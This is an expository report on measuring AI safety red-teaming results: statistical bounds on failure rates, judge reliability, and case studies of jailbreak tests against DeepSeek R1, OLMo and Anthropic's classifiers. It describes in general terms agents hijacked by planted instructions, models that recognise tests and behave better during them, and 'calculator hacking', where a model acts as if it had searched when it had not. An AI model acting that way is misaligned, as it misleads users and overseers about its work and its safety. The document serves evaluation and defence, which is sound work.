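Written rules can fix some causes of disagreement among raters but not others. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes: misunderstanding of the task, ambiguous rules, and differing values. To tell them apart, they trained a simple model on each rater's labels to find which features of a conversation led that person to call it unsafe. They used this method on 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated.

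Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Better instructions would help. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The guidelines didn't cover this case, so they needed a new rule. Differences in values are harder to resolve. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters as a group considered this unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while raters with a high-school education or less considered it safe.

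If the pharmacy chain decided whether its assistant may recommend tea, raters would know which label to apply. The rule would make their labels more consistent without changing anyone's opinion about tea. High agreement after training may therefore show only that the raters have learned the chain's opinion.

### Whether changing the rule changes the verdict

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested the effect of a definition more directly. They gave AI judges records of what AI agents had done and asked whether each agent had complied with a written policy. They kept the records the same and changed only the policy.

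One test replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, "any violation" became "clear and significant violations". This changed between 32 and 71 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the judge, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed 59 per cent of its verdicts, all in that direction. The choice of definition will therefore still matter as judges become more capable.

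These percentages exaggerate what would happen in ordinary use. For one of their two collections of records, Weng and colleagues had human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels differ in only about a tenth of that collection, but the researchers deliberately made such cases half of their main sample from it. Differences in a tenth of cases would still be enough to change many launch decisions.

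In another test, the researchers reworded the policy, and three people checked that each pair of versions had the same meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts, beyond the changes seen when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Adding irrelevant details, such as a version number, changed between 2.5 and 10.5 per cent. Rewording affected GPT-5.6 Sol no more than repetition did, but repeating the same prompt changed 6.3 per cent of its verdicts.

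Judges seem to react more strongly to real changes in a policy than to rewording, although Weng and colleagues conclude that the two effects are comparable. In their results for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, switching to a lenient policy changed 32 per cent of verdicts, while rewording changed 3.6 per cent on average. A company should still keep the policy's exact wording fixed between test rounds, since an effect of 3.6 points could hide a real drop in the failure rate from 3 per cent to 1.

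More detailed rules can also make judges agree more closely. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate checklist for each of 200 harmful questions, listing what a useful answer would have to contain. Replacing a general instruction with these checklists reduced the variance between three AI judges by at least 76 per cent. The judges only had to look for particular facts or steps, rather than decide what harm was.

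Under this system, the best of ten jailbreak methods scored about 30 per cent, although rates above 90 had been reported for some of them. The stricter definition accounts for only part of this drop, because Huang and colleagues also changed the questions and gave partial credit, so a reply that met two of four points counted as half a success. Another drawback of checklists is that a judge may ignore a dangerous detail that nobody listed.

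### Judges that read the policy

A company could buy a ready-made safety classifier instead of writing checklists, but *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that the classifier may have been trained to flag different things from those the company prohibits. For example, a pharmacy's classifier would catch threats and slurs but may not flag dose recommendations, which the pharmacy's assistant must never give.

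Newer classifiers take the company's own policy as an input. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained one to judge the actions of AI agents and list the rules the agents broke. Suppose the pharmacy assistant tries to open a stranger's order and the database blocks it. The assistant has broken a rule if the policy prohibits trying to open such orders, but not if it prohibits only disclosing them.

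A mid-sized version of AdaGuard gave the right verdict in 89.3 per cent of cases on its developers' own test and 71.8 per cent on another. The classifier they built it from, which uses a fixed list of harms, scored 59.0 and 51.6 per cent, and caught only 27 and 2 per cent of the violations. These results show that a general classifier is a poor substitute for one that applies the company's rules. They don't show how often ordinary policies lead to different verdicts, because AdaGuard's developers deliberately included cases where changing the rules reverses the verdict.

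Judges of this kind can perform poorly when several policies apply at once. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger of two such models was right on all the policies at once in 46.3 per cent of cases. This measure is demanding, since a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could do better than a model that worked directly from the policy.

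The pharmacy has no such collection of examples, so a judge that reads the policy is probably its best option for sorting replies. The pharmacy should give the judge one rule at a time. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a human rater and an AI judge given the same policy and scoring guidelines reached a kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 on whether replies were safe, depending on the language. Agreement that high is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a different policy.

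### Examples and measurements

Many red teamers are looking for examples of failure rather than trying to measure anything, so it doesn't matter to them whether a failure took one try or 392. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, calling such findings a kind of "existence proof", and instead criticize people who compare success rates.

The chest-pain reply was an example of this kind, since the chain could fix it without a definition or a rate. But teams that collect examples often end up counting them. Once a team reports that attacks succeeded 3 per cent of the time, or less often than last month, it is making a measurement and needs everything a measurement requires.

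When people disagree about whether an output is harmful, even a single example counts as a failure only under some criterion. Without one, a tester who presents a chatbot's reply recommending tea as a failure has shown only that the chatbot recommended tea.

### An experiment with saved replies

The evidence so far mixes the effect of having a definition of failure with the effects of different judges, prompts and numbers of tries. An experiment could separate them by having people judge the same saved replies with and without a policy.

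The pharmacy chain could supply 2,000 replies, half from before it installed a new filter and half from after, with obvious and borderline cases in their natural proportions. Researchers would randomly divide trained raters into four groups. The first would decide only whether each reply was unsafe. The second would apply the chain's full policy, the third would apply the same policy in different words, and the fourth would apply a stricter one. Several people in each group would rate every reply without knowing which version of the assistant had produced it.

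The researchers would compare the failure rates, whether each group found that the filter had helped, and whether the assistant would meet a limit set beforehand. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would be too low, because 2,000 replies are far too few to test a rate that low. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much variation to expect from wording alone.

If the group without a policy reached the same decisions as the group with one, the critics would be right that, for this product, the definition mainly affects the wording. If the decisions differed by more than rewording could explain, the missing definition would have changed the result. The fourth group would show whether the chain's choice of definition matters. Any sensible policy might lead to the same decision, or how strict the policy is might matter more than having one.

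On present evidence, the groups would probably agree about replies that give a plainly dangerous dose and disagree about plays, cough remedies and partial refusals. If so, the definition of failure would matter most for an assistant that no longer makes obvious mistakes, because most of its remaining failures would be borderline replies.

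## What test results can show about a threshold

Suppose testers make 500 independent attempts to get a dangerous dose out of the pharmacy assistant, and three succeed. The observed failure rate is 0.6 per cent, and the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.5 per cent. The assistant would easily meet a limit of 5 per cent, but it fails the chain's actual limit of 1 in 10,000. A larger test would be very unlikely to change that result, because an assistant that only just met the limit would fail three or more times in only about 1 in 50,000 tests of this size.

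Without a threshold, people can use the same test result to argue that a system is safe enough or that it is not. The head of online sales can point out that the assistant resisted 99.4 per cent of attacks. The chief pharmacist can answer that, at 2,000 hostile attempts a month, customers would receive about 12 dangerous answers. Both figures are correct, and more testing would not settle how many dangerous answers are too many.

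A count of failures without the number of attempts supports even less. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry group, gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which is a failure rate of 1 in 2 if there were 1,000 attempts but 1 in 20,000 if there were 10 million.

Critics of numerical limits can still object that a limit as strict as the pharmacy's only looks precise, because nobody can check whether the assistant meets it. Whether they are right depends on how many attempts testers can make and how well those attempts represent the danger.

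### The rule of three

Now suppose that none of the 500 attempts succeeds. The failure rate may still be above zero, since a rare failure can easily stay hidden in a test of this size. If the assistant fails with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

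(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is close to:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 clean attempts it gives an upper bound of 0.6 per cent, which is sixty times the pharmacy's limit. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 clean attempts. Real customers would take 15 months to make that many hostile attempts, so the chain can't simply launch the assistant and wait for the evidence. The table shows how the required number of attempts grows if some succeed.

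| Failures observed | Attempts needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

These figures assume that the judge catches every dangerous answer. If it missed one in six, the 30,000 would rise to about 36,000.

The 95 per cent describes the test, though people often misread it as the probability that the assistant meets the limit. An assistant with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 would get through 30,000 attempts without a failure only 5 per cent of the time. Assistants that are safer than the limit requires also often fail this test. One that was twice as safe would pass about 22 per cent of the time, and one that was ten times as safe about 74 per cent. If the chain planned 77,500 attempts and allowed up to three failures, the ten-times-safer assistant would pass 99 per cent of the time.

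The policy should also state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which limits the rate from below as well as from above. With a two-sided interval, the pharmacy would need about 36,900 clean attempts for the same limit.

### How much a clean result should change a decision

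The rule of three gives a bound, but a manager also wants to know how much weight to give a clean result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) provides formulas for this. Kaur works for APIsec Research Labs, part of a security firm with an interest in the value of skilled testing, but anyone can check the formulas.

Kaur compares two possibilities. Either the system fails at an unacceptable rate, or it fails at an acceptable one, which is half as high in the main examples. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability in the unacceptable case divided by its probability in the acceptable case:

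likelihood ratio = [(1 − unacceptable rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and smaller ratios are stronger evidence of safety. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000, a clean result on AdvBench has a ratio of 0.77, meaning it is 0.77 times as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should still put the chance of the unacceptable rate at about 44 per cent.

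Solving for n gives the number of clean attempts needed to reach a required ratio:

n ≈ −ln(required ratio) / (unacceptable rate − acceptable rate)

The required ratio depends on what a mistake would cost. Under Kaur's rule, a company releases the system if the expected cost of releasing an unsafe one is no greater than the expected cost of delaying a safe one. This leads to:

required ratio = 1 / (cost ratio × prior odds)

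The cost ratio is how many times worse a wrong release is than a needless delay. The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. Suppose the chief pharmacist considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds. The required ratio is then 0.01, and distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 takes 92,097 clean attempts. If earlier evidence had already lowered the odds to 1 to 10, the required ratio would be 0.1, which takes 46,049 clean attempts.

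Kaur calculates the number of clean attempts needed for several purposes. The columns of the table are different unacceptable rates.

| Purpose of the clean result | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Rule out the unacceptable rate at 95 per cent confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
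| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Existing tests are large enough to be useful for harms that an unsafe system would produce once in 100 attempts. AdvBench, for example, could cut the odds that a system is unsafe more than tenfold. For harms at 1 in 10,000, none of the eight test sets that Kaur examined is nearly large enough, as the largest has 2,100 prompts. Comparing two systems takes more prompts than checking one against a limit. Testers need about 3,700 prompts for each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

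A testing budget therefore implies a rate below which clean results are too weak. If testers can afford at most N attempts, and the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, that rate is:

lowest testable rate ≈ −2 × ln(required ratio) / N

If the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from 100,000 attempts cannot even halve the odds. For the chief pharmacist's ratio of 0.01, the lowest testable rate is about 1 in 10,900, so the pharmacy's limit is barely testable. Kaur does not say that any catastrophic harm is rarer than this, because nobody has reliable figures. But if one is, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

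The figure of 100,000 attempts is an assumption, and it is low for a large developer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. With that many attempts, the lowest rate at which a clean result could still halve the odds falls to about 1 in a million. This helps with moderately rare harms, but it is still far too few attempts to test a limit of one in a billion.

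The likelihood ratio and the upper bound can support different conclusions. One failure in 30,000 attempts would put the pharmacy's upper bound at about 1.6 in 10,000, so the assistant would fail its test. But an assistant at the limit would fail three times on average, and one at half the limit 1.5 times, so a single failure favours the safer possibility by about 2.2 to 1. This also qualifies Kaur's claim that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. In Kaur's example, with 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 1 per cent, a single failure is fewer than expected under either possibility, so it also counts in the system's favour.

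### Attempts that resemble one another

All these numbers refer to independent attempts. Testers usually reach large numbers by rewording a smaller set of ideas, and if the assistant resists one version of the school play, it will probably resist most of the others. The usual correction is to divide the number of attempts by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the number of attempts in each group of similar prompts, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Suppose the pharmacy's testers write 1,200 scenarios in 25 wordings each, and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so their 30,000 attempts have an effective sample size of about 8,800. A clean result would rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 2,900, not 1 in 10,000. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for the final figure. The chain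 would have to estimate the correlation from its trial week, because a clean round has no failures to use.

Rewording questions is still worth the effort. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful questions 25 times, without trying to trick the system under test. For one question to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 per cent with the worst rewording. A tester who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have judged the model safe on that question.

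Companies also need to state what they are counting. Kaur discusses a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which the company sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. From this, readers can estimate that between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent of prompts would produce such a reply. But they can't work out the rate per reply, which is what users receive, because the result doesn't show how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

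If an expert red teamer sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial would require someone else to start again without knowing what the first person learned. Kaur thinks companies are most likely to misuse the formulas in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial. The pharmacy should therefore count only its independent automated attempts towards the 30,000 and report the experts' campaigns separately.

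### Testing the testers

A clean result may mean only that the testers were bad at finding failures. To check this, the pharmacy can give them a positive control, a system it knows is unsafe. It could copy the assistant, switch off the filter and delete the instruction about doses. If the testers can't get a dangerous dose out of the copy, their failure to get one out of the real assistant is little evidence that the assistant is safe.

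A control this crude would only prove that the testers can find an obvious weakness. The chain should also prepare copies with subtler faults, such as a filter that misses doses written out in words, and mix them in with the real assistant so that the testers don't know which they are attacking. The same exercise would show whether the judge recognises a dangerous dose.

AI developers often make versions of a model that don't refuse, and these are suitable controls. According to Kaur, developers almost never report how often their testers succeed against these versions. Even a good control can mislead if the real model recognises tests and behaves better during them, because the testers' success against the control would then overstate what they can find in the real model.

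### Test prompts and real users

A clean result applies to the kind of prompts tested. Extending it to real use assumes that real prompts are similar, however many were tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the real requests came from ordinary users. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check.

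Models can also often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as one or the other. It recognised at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each traditional test, and mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests.

Their alternative is to simulate deployment. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove its last reply, and have the new model replace it. Automated judges then count the misbehaviour, which gives a forecast that the company can check after release. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half. This method correctly predicted whether the content would become more or less common in 12 of them, and tests made of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7.

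The method was worse at predicting exact rates, which a threshold requires. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release and failed afterwards. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect to reduce.

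The pharmacy could run its customers' old messages, with the names removed, through each new version of the assistant. This test would cover a realistic mix of questions, but not the tricks that people invent after the launch. It would also probably miss very rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a million.

### Registering the test in advance

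Even an honest 30,000-attempt test is meaningless if the chain can repeat it until no failures occur. An assistant exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, so after 14 rounds it has a slightly better than even chance of having passed at least once. Extending a test also makes a wrong approval more likely. If the chain responds to one failure in 30,000 attempts by continuing to 47,400, the number the table gives for one failure, the overall chance of approving an assistant exactly at the limit rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent, because the assistant has a second opportunity to pass.

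Kaur therefore recommends that, before testing, developers publicly register the harms, the rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule. The pharmacy would add the number of attempts and permitted failures to the frozen policy and promise to report every round.

Williams and colleagues did something similar for GPT-5.4. One of their registered hypotheses was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies. They derived this figure from their sample size of about 700,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average and very probably at least 10 times, which they assumed was enough for their audit to notice it. The audit found nothing new. Because they had fixed the threshold, readers can infer that any behaviour the audit missed was probably rarer than 3 in 100,000 replies, if the assumption about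 the audit is right.

The registration made changes visible, though it did not prevent them. The team improved its method after the model's release and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Later it found two mistakes in the registered figures, and correcting them weakened its results. Williams and colleagues report all three versions and say that readers should not treat the corrected comparison with difficult prompts as confirmatory. If a company registered its threshold and then moved it, that change would be visible in the same way.

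### Skilled attacks with few trials

Red teamers can fairly object that counting prompts undervalues skill, and Kaur's formula supports them. Suppose a campaign by experts succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it fails against a new system, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. With an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts to provide as much evidence. If three independent campaigns all failed, the ratio would be about 0.0014, which is roughly seven times stronger evidence than the chief pharmacist requires.

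Kaur invented these percentages as an illustration. If the experts also broke into 85 per cent of safe systems, one failed campaign would give a ratio of only 0.67, and five would give 0.13. A high attack success rate therefore does not guarantee useful evidence, because the attack must also separate safe systems from unsafe ones. A positive control can show how often the experts break into an unsafe system. Measuring how often they break into a safe one is harder, because the company first needs a system that everybody agrees is safe enough.

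Expert campaigns also don't measure the rate that the pharmacy's policy limits. The Technology Coalition notes that manual red teaming generally isn't meant to produce statistically representative results. If experts fail to extract a dangerous dose in a week, ordinary customers will probably find it hard too, but nobody can convert that result into a rate per 10,000 attempts. If the experts succeed, the assistant may still meet its limit. Expert campaigns are better suited to a safeguard threshold that specifies who the attackers are and how long they have, because each campaign then tests that threshold directly.

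### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Another reply is that testers can learn about failures before any occur. A model's responses to the same prompt vary, so testing a prompt once can mislead. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single response differed from the majority verdict across 20 responses about 7.5 per cent of the time. A prompt that usually gets a refusal may still get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among many more prompts.

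Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer with probability 10^−4, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10^−2. The exponent has halved, and Jones and colleagues found that it tends to shrink by about the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts would therefore be 10^−1, or 1 in 10. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, on a scale where this pattern is straight.

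The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 later prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. They assumed that the later prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, and they never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

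Later work shows that the forecast can fail even when that assumption holds. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low, even though they had randomly split a single set of prompts into test prompts and later ones. They explain that a small test can miss a rare but unusually dangerous kind of prompt, so the line describes only the common kinds. For instance, the pharmacy's test might contain no customer who pastes in a vet's instructions for a large dog. They propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, which cut the squared error on these prompts to about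 a third.

Other researchers make rare failures more common during the test and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, then sample replies from it. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely in the altered version as in the original, it counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. The method requires access to the model's weights, so the pharmacy's developer could use it but the pharmacy could not.

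Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, focus on the inputs instead. They found that a few details caused most mistakes in school mathematics problems. On one problem, a model made 82 per cent of its errors when a particular fraction was 2/7. By sampling such cases more often and giving each less weight, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs. If dangerous doses cluster in the same way, the pharmacy could need far fewer tests. But the method has to find some failures before it can identify which cases to sample more often, and Kim and colleagues left out problems on which a model failed too rarely.

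In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. Their method requires neither access to the model's weights nor known failures. However, they generated their prompts artificially, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

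Proving that a system exceeds a limit is easier than proving that it stays within one. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful replies to a single prompt and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The true chance of harm for that prompt cannot be lower than this total, so if the total is above the limit, the model has failed on that prompt. A total below the limit does not show that the model has passed, because the search may have missed some harmful replies.

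A developer that used forecasts to check a threshold would need a wide safety margin. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across a whole deployment, which is closer to what a risk threshold limits. With 1,000 test prompts, those forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, so a forecast of 1 in 20,000 would be weak support for a limit of 1 in 10,000. A forecast of 1 in a million would leave room for a 20-fold error, as long as the test had not missed a whole kind of prompt.

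## Deployed systems tested with and without stated thresholds

The pharmacy chain can compare its results with a limit it wrote down beforehand. People who test real AI systems often have no such limit, because the developer never published one or published one for a different harm. This matters less when a system fails so badly that any sensible limit would lead to the same verdict, as some do.

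### DeepSeek and tests without a pass mark

R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was such a system. By the end of the month, researchers at Cisco, which sells security software for AI, and the University of Pennsylvania had tested it. They drew 50 prompts at random from the 400 in HarmBench and had a program search for a jailbreak for each. It found one for every prompt, an attack success rate of 100 per cent. Software checked for refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

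Fifty prompts were enough to show that R1 was unsafe, though they are far too few to show that a system is safe. If the program could jailbreak R1 on fewer than 94 per cent of HarmBench's prompts, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on all 50 in a random sample, so R1 would have failed almost any limit anyone might propose.

The lack of a stated limit matters more for R1's competitors than for R1. The attacks succeeded 26 per cent of the time against OpenAI's o1 and 36 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Cisco said other leading models showed "at least partial resistance". Fortune (2025) wrote that R1 "failed every single test", and by the same standard o1 failed 13 of the 50 tests. A company could conclude that o1 was harder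 to jailbreak than R1, but not that o1 was safe enough to use.

The comparison with other models hardly supports Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, may have damaged R1's safety. OpenAI also trained o1 to reason step by step, but it did much better. Meta's Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1, with an attack success rate of 96 per cent according to Futurism's *DeepSeek failed every security test*. DeepSeek may simply have put little work into refusals, as a reader commented under Cisco's article.

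In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a larger evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

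A buyer choosing between these models should take such large differences seriously, but NIST's announcement doesn't specify a rate at which any model would be acceptable. An 8 per cent answer rate might be tolerable for requests about petty fraud but not for requests about nerve agents. The 12-fold difference is even harder to use without the underlying rates. If the American agents obeyed 0.5 per cent of the planted instructions, DeepSeek's obeyed 6 per cent, and a company might manage that risk by having staff approve important actions. If the rates were 5 and 60 per cent, the company should probably not use either.

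When testers only compare systems with each other, the result also depends on which systems they choose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said CAISI's evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The contrast between American and foreign models would probably have been smaller if CAISI had included older American models such as Llama 3.1. A fixed limit would have applied to every model regardless of nationality.

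*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models and did not test DeepSeek's own service. The results therefore describe the risk to a company that hosts the models itself without adding a filter, and may not apply to users of DeepSeek's app.

### OLMo and the claims in its model card

Over two days at the DEF CON security conference in August 2024, 495 people attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had a written standard to test against, though not a numerical one. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the results against OLMo's model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and performance. A flaw was any unexpected behaviour "outside of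 the defined intent and scope of the model design". Participants had to show that a flaw was important, support it with evidence and explain how it contradicted the documentation.

The organisers deliberately made the model card too ambitious to give the hackers something to disprove. It described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and stated that a separate filter, WildGuard, would stop harmful uses. Participants submitted 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 prize money.

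The main dispute was about how much evidence a report needed. One participant, a security engineer, sent in single prompts that had produced harmful replies. The panel rejected them because a language model's replies vary, and one bad reply doesn't show that the filter fails systematically. This frustrated the engineer, in whose field one working attack proves a vulnerability.

The panel responded on the first day by offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then submitted many individual jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying for them. The engineer, frustrated again, talked to the panel several times, learned to demonstrate patterns and eventually earned $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. Volunteers who took the participants' side helped others improve their reports in the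 same way.

Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that "all common uses" could include legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, and some of it was wrong or invented. The institute had ruled out this use in another document, which participants had not seen. The panel accepted the finding and added the exclusion to the model card.

The panel also found a fault in its own system while reading the reports. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software asked OLMo to answer again with instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. This setting, which participants didn't know about, made jailbreaks easier, so some reports that seemed to be about the filter were partly about how the organisers had connected it.

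The model card made many of these arguments easier to settle because participants and the panel could discuss whether a reply contradicted a published claim, which is usually a narrower question than whether the reply was bad. The panel still had to use its judgment and consult experts when a reply was harmful only if the user had bad intentions, or was illegal or taboo in one country and acceptable in another.

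A numerical threshold would have helped with the main dispute. If the card had stated that WildGuard would stop at least 95 per cent of a defined set of jailbreaks, the engineer would have known from the start what to disprove. Because nobody had defined what counted as a systematic failure, the panel changed the rules during the competition. A trial week like the pharmacy's might have exposed the problem, but the organisers had only three months to plan the event.

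The change about legal advice altered only the documentation, not the model. McGregor and colleagues believe it makes responsible users much less likely to rely on invented case law. That may be true of people who read model cards, but everyone else could still get the same advice. McGregor and colleagues also discuss the opposite approach of listing only the permitted uses, as the pharmacy's policy does.

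Most of the 200 reports concerned the content filter, because DEF CON attracts people who enjoy getting past filters, so the number of reports is not a failure rate. The organisers logged every prompt and reply, so participants could not show the panel only the failures. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the logged data.

### Public exercises with defined failures

Other public exercises defined failure more narrowly. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three, all from late 2024. In a pilot for ARIA, a programme of the US standards agency NIST, 457 people enrolled to attack three language models in invented products. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors or plan absurd trips, and a film guide reveal spoilers, which injure nobody but are clearly a failure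 in a product meant to avoid them.

Participants were to produce as many violations as they could, and the scenarios did not specify how many would be too many. The organisers could still rank participants without such a threshold, and they picked red teamers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held at a security conference in October.

In that exercise, two teams attacked office software from four suppliers, using six risk categories derived from a published NIST list. They also assessed whether the list was useful for red teaming. Kennedy and colleagues were responding to critics who consider such lists too general to apply to a particular product or country.

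The third exercise, organised with Singapore's media regulator, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages, and its findings provided data for new benchmarks. Kennedy and colleagues argue that members of the public know local norms that a developer's staff do not. This is plausible, particularly for bias in nine languages, but measuring the advantage would require an in-house team to attack the same systems for the same length of time.

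### Anthropic's bug bounties and internal red team

Anthropic has tested the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests by offering bug bounties, which are cash rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an eight-level challenge from early 2025. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single universal jailbreak. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system, and four teams passed every level.

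The stated criterion made the result easy to interpret. A universal jailbreak existed, so the classifiers in that test could not withstand a large group of determined attackers. HackerOne describes one team's method as "borderline-universal", so even this criterion left room for judgment. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total, while the two advertised prizes add up to $30,000.

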